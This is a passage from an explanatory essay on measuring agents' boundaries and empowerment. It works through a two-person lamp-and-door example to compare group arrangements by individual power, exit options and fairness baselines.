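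Autonomy alone is also an unreliable guide to an agent's boundary, because it never falls as the boundary grows. Two strangers who each always wear their favourite colour might have 1 bit of autonomy each and 2 bits together. Requiring non-closure to fall too prevents them from being counted as one agent, because their non-closure is already zero.

A third measure is autonomy minus the part of it that remains once the surroundings are known. Krakauer and colleagues expect it to be high for colonies, whose members and surroundings are closely intertwined. The published version, *The information theory of individuality* (2020), distinguishes organismal, colonial and driven individuals by how much they inherit from their own past and how much they depend on their environment.

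All these measures need consistent records over time, and someone has to choose the variables and the time step. *Information dynamics and the emergence of high-order individuality in ecosystems* applies the approach to groups of species in model ecosystems, using the size of each population. It represents a group's surroundings by the total population of all other species. If one outside species gains as many members as another loses, this total stays the same, so the calculation could miss their influence on the group.

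### Copies, and worlds without natural boundaries

*Individuality from information and intervention* (Doubrovinski, 2026) combines the two approaches. Anthropic's model Claude wrote the paper's text and proofs under Doubrovinski's direction. The paper begins with the problem of exact copies. Two identical objects have the same contents, but a change to one need not affect the other. The method is therefore to change the contents of a region and look for later regions from which the change could be reconstructed. These regions must be connected, close to the smallest possible size, and easy to locate with a short computer program.

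The main example is a grid on which each cell is on or off. At every step, a cell turns on if an odd number of its four neighbours were on, and off otherwise. Doubrovinski proves that a square pattern q cells wide splits into four separate individuals by step q. But under this rule, no region is more of an individual than any other region of the same shape, so the grid has no natural boundaries. In some systems, there may be no correct answer to where one agent ends and the next begins.

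This method requires the exact rule and full state of a deterministic system, and the ability to alter any region of it. It also relies on the length of the shortest program for a task, which no general procedure can compute. Doubrovinski has yet to find a system in which the method provably picks out a natural boundary, and expects that such a system would need something like a membrane that repairs itself.

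Even a clear boundary doesn't show what the individual's actions are. In a system with fixed rules, everything follows those rules, but an empowerment calculation assumes that the agent could act in several ways. Biehl and Polani (2017), in *Action and perception for spatiotemporal patterns*, suggest that an entity acts when a different entity could have occupied the same place, in exactly the same surroundings, and then done something else, so that no one could have predicted what happened from the surroundings alone. Their definition needs an existing list of entities, and it would count purely random events as actions unless that list excludes them.

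### Layers of goals within one agent

A single agent can also act on several time scales. A woman going to work decides to catch the train, then to cross the road, then to move her foot. *Hierarchical Empowerment* (2023) builds learning programs in this way. Each layer has a policy for reaching goals, and every layer above the lowest acts by setting a goal for the layer below. Each layer also learns its *goal space*, the range of goals it can be given.

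The robot on the open grid shows why this helps. A lower layer that can reach any of 61 squares within five steps gives the upper layer 61 choices. Two choices in a row cover ten steps and can reach 221 squares, which gives an empowerment of 7.79 bits. Calculating this means checking 61 × 61 = 3,721 pairs of goals instead of almost ten million sequences of moves.

The result can be too low if the goals leave something out. If the robot can also push boxes, a list of squares omits its control over them. The result also depends on the shape of the goal space. The program represents this space as a rectangle with a centre and a width in each direction, but the 61 squares form a diamond, so any rectangle either leaves out some reachable squares or includes some unreachable ones.

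Ringstrom (2023), in *Why Open-Ended Agency Should be Formalized on Hierarchical Empowerment-Gain Maximization*, argues that such layered empowerment is a better basis than reward for agents that must find new goals throughout their lives.

A layered agent resembles a firm in which managers set targets for their staff, but its lower layer has no aims beyond the goals it receives, so it loses nothing if the upper layer stops setting a certain square as a goal. Employees have their own aims, and may lose the ability to pursue them by following a manager's orders. Measuring the whole robot's capacity is therefore enough, whereas a firm requires separate measurements for its members.

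Whether layers count as one agent or several depends on their aims, not their number. Under Kenton and colleagues' test, two layers trained on different objectives might count as two agents, like the actor and the critic. If designers also rewarded the lower layer for saving energy, it might learn to ignore distant goals. The upper layer would then be like a principal whose agent has other priorities. It could still nominally choose among 61 squares, but that number would overstate what it could bring about.

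## Checking the parts and the whole together: a worked example

The example below uses a system with two sub-agents and a single step, which is simple enough to measure exactly, unlike a firm or a family. It is invented for illustration, but the measures come from the literature.

Anna and Ben each have a lamp, and they are near a heavy door. Each can leave their lamp off, switch it on, or push the door. Pushing takes both hands, so anyone who pushes leaves their lamp off. The door opens only if both push. Each of them wants one of three things, with equal probability: their own lamp on, their own lamp off, or the door open.

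The two agents act once, at the same time, and both see the full result. The starting position is known, as in the corridor of Capdepuy and colleagues. Each goal is either attained or not after that one step, with no discount and with ζ = 2. The goals leave out the starting state, so individual power can fall below zero. Heitzig and Potham also leave it out when they compare their measure with empowerment.

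The nine pairs of actions lead to five different results: both lamps on, only Anna's on, only Ben's on, both lamps off with the door closed, and the door open.

### Four ways to run the pair

If Anna and Ben act separately, each can turn their lamp on or off with certainty. If one of them wants the door open, they succeed only if the other wants it open too, which happens one time in three. Each person's individual power, which combines these capabilities, is log₂(1 + 1 + 1/9) = 1.08 bits.

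When the pair choose independently, their total capacity is about 2.30 bits. They reach it if each switches the lamp on about 40% of the time and pushes about 43% of the time. Their joint capacity is slightly higher, at log₂ 5 ≈ 2.32 bits, because by coordinating they can make all five results equally likely.

Now suppose they adopt a rule that both push if either asks. Anyone who wants the door open gets it, and anyone who wants their lamp off gets that too, since pushing leaves it off. Someone who wants their lamp on fails if the other wants the door, so the capability for "lamp on" is 2/3 and individual power is log₂(4/9 + 1 + 1) = 1.29 bits. The pair can also reach the full 2.32 bits with independent requests, because all five results are equally likely if each person asks for the door about 11% of the time and otherwise chooses "on" and "off" equally often. Both parts gain power, and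 the whole gains too, but only by 0.02 bits.

Under a third arrangement, a commander picks each of the five results equally often, regardless of what Anna and Ben want, and they carry out the choice. Anna's lamp is on in two of the five results and off in three, and the door is open in one. Her individual power is log₂(4/25 + 9/25 + 1/25) = −0.84 bits, and so is Ben's. Because their wishes make no difference, each has zero empowerment, while the whole still has 2.32 bits.

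The pair could also do better without a rule or a commander. Someone who wants their lamp off loses nothing by pushing. If both always do so, whoever wants the door open gets it unless the other wants their lamp on. The capability for the door rises from 1/3 to 2/3, the other two capabilities stay at 1, and individual power is again 1.29 bits.

| Arrangement | Capability: lamp on / lamp off / door | Individual power of each (bits) | Empowerment of each (bits) | Capacity of the whole (bits) |
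|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting separately | 1 / 1 / 0.33 | 1.08 | 1.11 | 2.30 |
| Both push if either asks | 0.67 / 1 / 1 | 1.29 | 0.82 | 2.32 |
| Push when you want your lamp off | 1 / 1 / 0.67 | 1.29 | 1.37 | 2.30 |
| Commander | 0.4 / 0.6 / 0.2 | −0.84 | 0 | 2.32 |

The last column gives the capacity for independent choices in the first three rows and the commander's capacity in the fourth. The empowerment figures apply when the other person's three wishes are equally likely.

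The rule affects individual power and empowerment differently. If Anna has to obey it, her empowerment falls from 1.11 to 0.82 bits, because Ben asks for the door a third of the time and her choice then has no effect. She has at least log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits if she can break the rule while Ben keeps it. She can then ask for the door every time, which makes Ben push, and choose whether to push, switch her lamp on or do nothing.

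The habit of pushing lowers neither person's capability for any goal, and it raises both individual power and empowerment. *Notes on Effective Freedom* uses a related test to compare sets of options across a range of possible preferences. One set offers more freedom if, for every preference in the range, it contains something better than anything in the other set. A weaker version for capabilities would require that no goal becomes harder to reach and at least one becomes easier. Compared with acting separately, the habit passes this weaker test, but the rule fails because it makes lighting one's lamp less certain.

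The axioms of Pattanaik and Xu require counting options. If an option means a goal that someone might reach, each of the first three arrangements has three, so counting would not separate them. It is also unclear whether the open door belongs on Ben's list, because it depends on Anna. Gravel, Laslier and Trannoy, in *Individual Freedom of Choice in a Social Setting*, note that researchers typically rank the sets of options open to an individual, which works best when those options don't depend on anyone else.

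As with the restaurant that serves everyone fish, individual power can be fairly high without any choice. A commander who always keeps both lamps on gives each person 0 bits. One who always opens the door gives each person 1 bit, almost as much as when they act separately, because their lamps are then also off and two of the three goals are certain. Empowerment is zero under both commanders, so it is worth reporting alongside individual power.

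Kulveit hopes for a theory that could describe a whole that is kind to its parts. He informally contrasts people whose minds resemble an "internal dictatorship", where many of their motives are suppressed, and people whose desires cooperate to mutual benefit. The commander and the habit of pushing are simple versions of these two cases. Ranking them by the capacity of the whole would put the commander ahead by 0.02 bits.

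### The procedure, step by step

The same check works for any composite agent that one can model in enough detail. Each step involves a choice that can change the result.

1. *Fix the boundary.* The whole has 2.32 bits under the commander only if the commander is part of it. If the commander is an outsider, Anna and Ben together have zero empowerment, because they only carry out orders.
2. *Fix the horizon.* Suppose a goal counts if someone attains it at any point within two steps. Under the rule, the pair can then open the door first and set the lamps afterwards. Nobody has to give anything up, and each has log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of individual power.
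3. *Fix the sensors.* If Anna could sense only her own lamp, her empowerment would be 1 bit when acting separately and 0.47 bits under the rule. The calculation would leave out the door, which is what the rule is for.
4. *List the goals and model the behaviour.* If each person wanted the door with probability p, individual power would be log₂(2 + p²) when they act separately and log₂(2 + (1 − p)²) under the rule. The rule is therefore an improvement only if p is below one half. Above that, people lose their light too often.
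5. *Choose a baseline for each part and for the whole.* The rule gains 0.02 bits for the whole compared with total capacity but nothing compared with joint capacity, which the pair could already have reached with a shared plan.
6. *Measure each part and the whole, and report the figures separately.* Both levels gain only if no part falls below its baseline and the whole rises above its own.

For a real firm, the fourth step would probably be the hardest. The fifth is a question of values as much as of measurement.

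### How the baseline changes the verdict

Suppose Anna has more say than Ben. Under a *tilted rule*, both push whenever she asks. If Ben asks while Anna wants her lamp on, a coin toss decides between them. Ben's capabilities are 2/3 for his lamp on, 1 for his lamp off and 5/6 for the door, which gives him 1.10 bits, compared with Anna's 1.43. Under an *Anna-first rule*, Anna wins every conflict and has 1.58 bits, while Ben has 0.92.

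One can compare Ben's position with at least four others. Before joining, when the two acted separately, he had 1.08 bits. If he left now and took his lamp, he would have 1 bit, because nobody would help him with the door. If the group disconnected his lamp when he left, he would have 0 bits, because only "lamp off" would remain possible. Under the equal rule, where both push if either asks, he would have 1.29 bits.

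| Ben's situation | His power (bits) | Against life before joining | Against leaving with his lamp | Against leaving without it | Against the equal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal rule | 1.29 | gain | gain | gain | same |
| Tilted rule | 1.10 | gain | gain | gain | loss |
| Anna-first rule | 0.92 | loss | loss | gain | loss |
| Commander | −0.84 | loss | loss | loss | loss |

The joint capacity of the whole is 2.32 bits in every row, so it can't be used to choose between them. Heitzig and Potham's inequality-averse total (with ξ = 2) also hides Ben's loss under the Anna-first rule, because it rises from 1.16 when the two act separately to 1.35 under that rule.

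### Life before joining

Comparing members with their own past is simple when records exist. Heitzig and Potham mention a similar baseline for AI systems, which could pursue some other aim on condition that people's long-term aggregate power never falls below its starting level. They warn that this condition may be impossible to meet. Such a baseline is also a weak test when people start with little power. If Anna and Ben began under the commander, even the Anna-first rule would count as a large gain for both.

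Some members, such as people born into a religious community or AI agents created for one team, have no earlier life outside the group to compare with. One would have to estimate what they could do if the group had never existed, which may be little more than guesswork.

### The option to leave

The option to leave exists in the present, so it avoids that problem. Warren (2011) argues in *Voting with Your Feet* that rights and capacities for exit can empower people effectively and with little effort, particularly those without a voice in decisions. Exit should also make those in charge more responsive.

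In the lamp example, under the Anna-first rule, Ben would gain 0.08 bits by leaving with his lamp, while Anna would fall from 1.58 bits to 1. She therefore has a reason to offer him better terms. Under the tilted rule, he would lose 0.10 bits by leaving, so his threat to leave is much less credible. Free exit protects about 1 bit of Ben's power, but not the 1.29 bits he would have under equal terms.

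Researchers disagree about whether the ability to leave is the only source of such influence. Schoppa, in *Taking Voice Seriously*, discusses a model by the political scientists William Clark, Matt Golder and Sona Golder, in which complaints work only if the people making them could leave. In their example, Swedish governments kept taxes on invested capital low because the Wallenberg family, which controlled 40% of the country's stock market, could have moved its money abroad. Schoppa replies that people who can't leave also gain influence, because they have more reason to organise, and that people for whom leaving is possible but difficult have the least. The two-person example can't test this, because Ben has nobody to organise with. In a larger group, a measure based only on what each member could do by leaving would miss the influence members have by acting together.

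A right to leave may also be of little use in practice. In *Exit, freedom and gender*, Kukathas (2013) writes that the nature and scope of such a right depend on the group, the society outside it, and the role and status of the person who wants to leave. Elsewhere Kukathas has defended a formal right of exit, while Susan Moller Okin argued for realistic rights of exit in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002). They disagree about whether permission to leave is enough or whether people must also be able to leave. Okin's view is the better one for a measure of capacity, because Ben is equally free to leave with or without his lamp, but leaving gives him 1 bit with it and 0 bits without it.

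The table also shows how a group can abuse this baseline. If the group disconnects the lamps of people who leave, the Anna-first rule counts as a gain instead of a loss, though no member is better off. An assessor should therefore check whether the group itself has made leaving worse.

Dependence matters even if nobody intends to leave, because groups can collapse. Heitzig and Potham suggest that an AI system should plan as if it had a small chance of breaking down at each step, so that it doesn't make people too dependent on it. The same adjustment works for groups. If the pair has a 10% chance of breaking up before it acts, the equal rule gives each person 1.24 bits if they can still act separately afterwards, but 1.12 bits if a breakup leaves them with dead lamps and a closed door.

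### A fairer arrangement

Ben has more power under the tilted rule than under any baseline except equal terms. Philosophers discuss the same pattern in cases of exploitation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) gives the example of a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. She is better off than with no deal, but worse off than with a fair one. *Exploitation's Grounding Problem* describes the difficulty of explaining why a deal that leaves the hiker better off would be wrong if the seller is permitted to walk away.

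One answer is to look at how the two sides divide the benefit. Compared with acting separately, Anna gains 0.35 bits and Ben gains 0.02 under the tilted rule, while each gains 0.21 under the equal rule. But according to the encyclopedia entry, unequal division can't explain every case of exploitation. If the hiker values her life at far more than $1,000, she gets most of the benefit, yet the price still seems unfair.

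More than one arrangement can also be fair. Anna and Ben each get 1.29 bits under both the equal rule and the habit of pushing, but the first favours people who want the door and the second favours people who want light. An assessor who uses a fair baseline has to say which arrangement it refers to and defend that choice.

An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry quotes a test from the economist John Roemer that avoids defining fairness directly. A group is exploited if its members would be better off under some "conditionally feasible alternative". By this test, Anna and Ben are exploited under the commander, because they could withdraw together and have at least 1.08 bits each. Whether Ben is exploited under the tilted rule depends on which alternatives one considers feasible. If he can only leave alone, he has no better alternative, but if he could find another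 partner on equal terms, he does.

For routine checks on a composite agent, the option to leave is probably the most practical baseline, as long as the assessor counts what members would actually lose by leaving and asks who imposed those losses. This baseline can show that members are trapped or would do better elsewhere, but not that they get a reasonable share of what the group makes possible. Any claim that members benefit fairly therefore also needs a comparison with at least one feasible, more equal arrangement.
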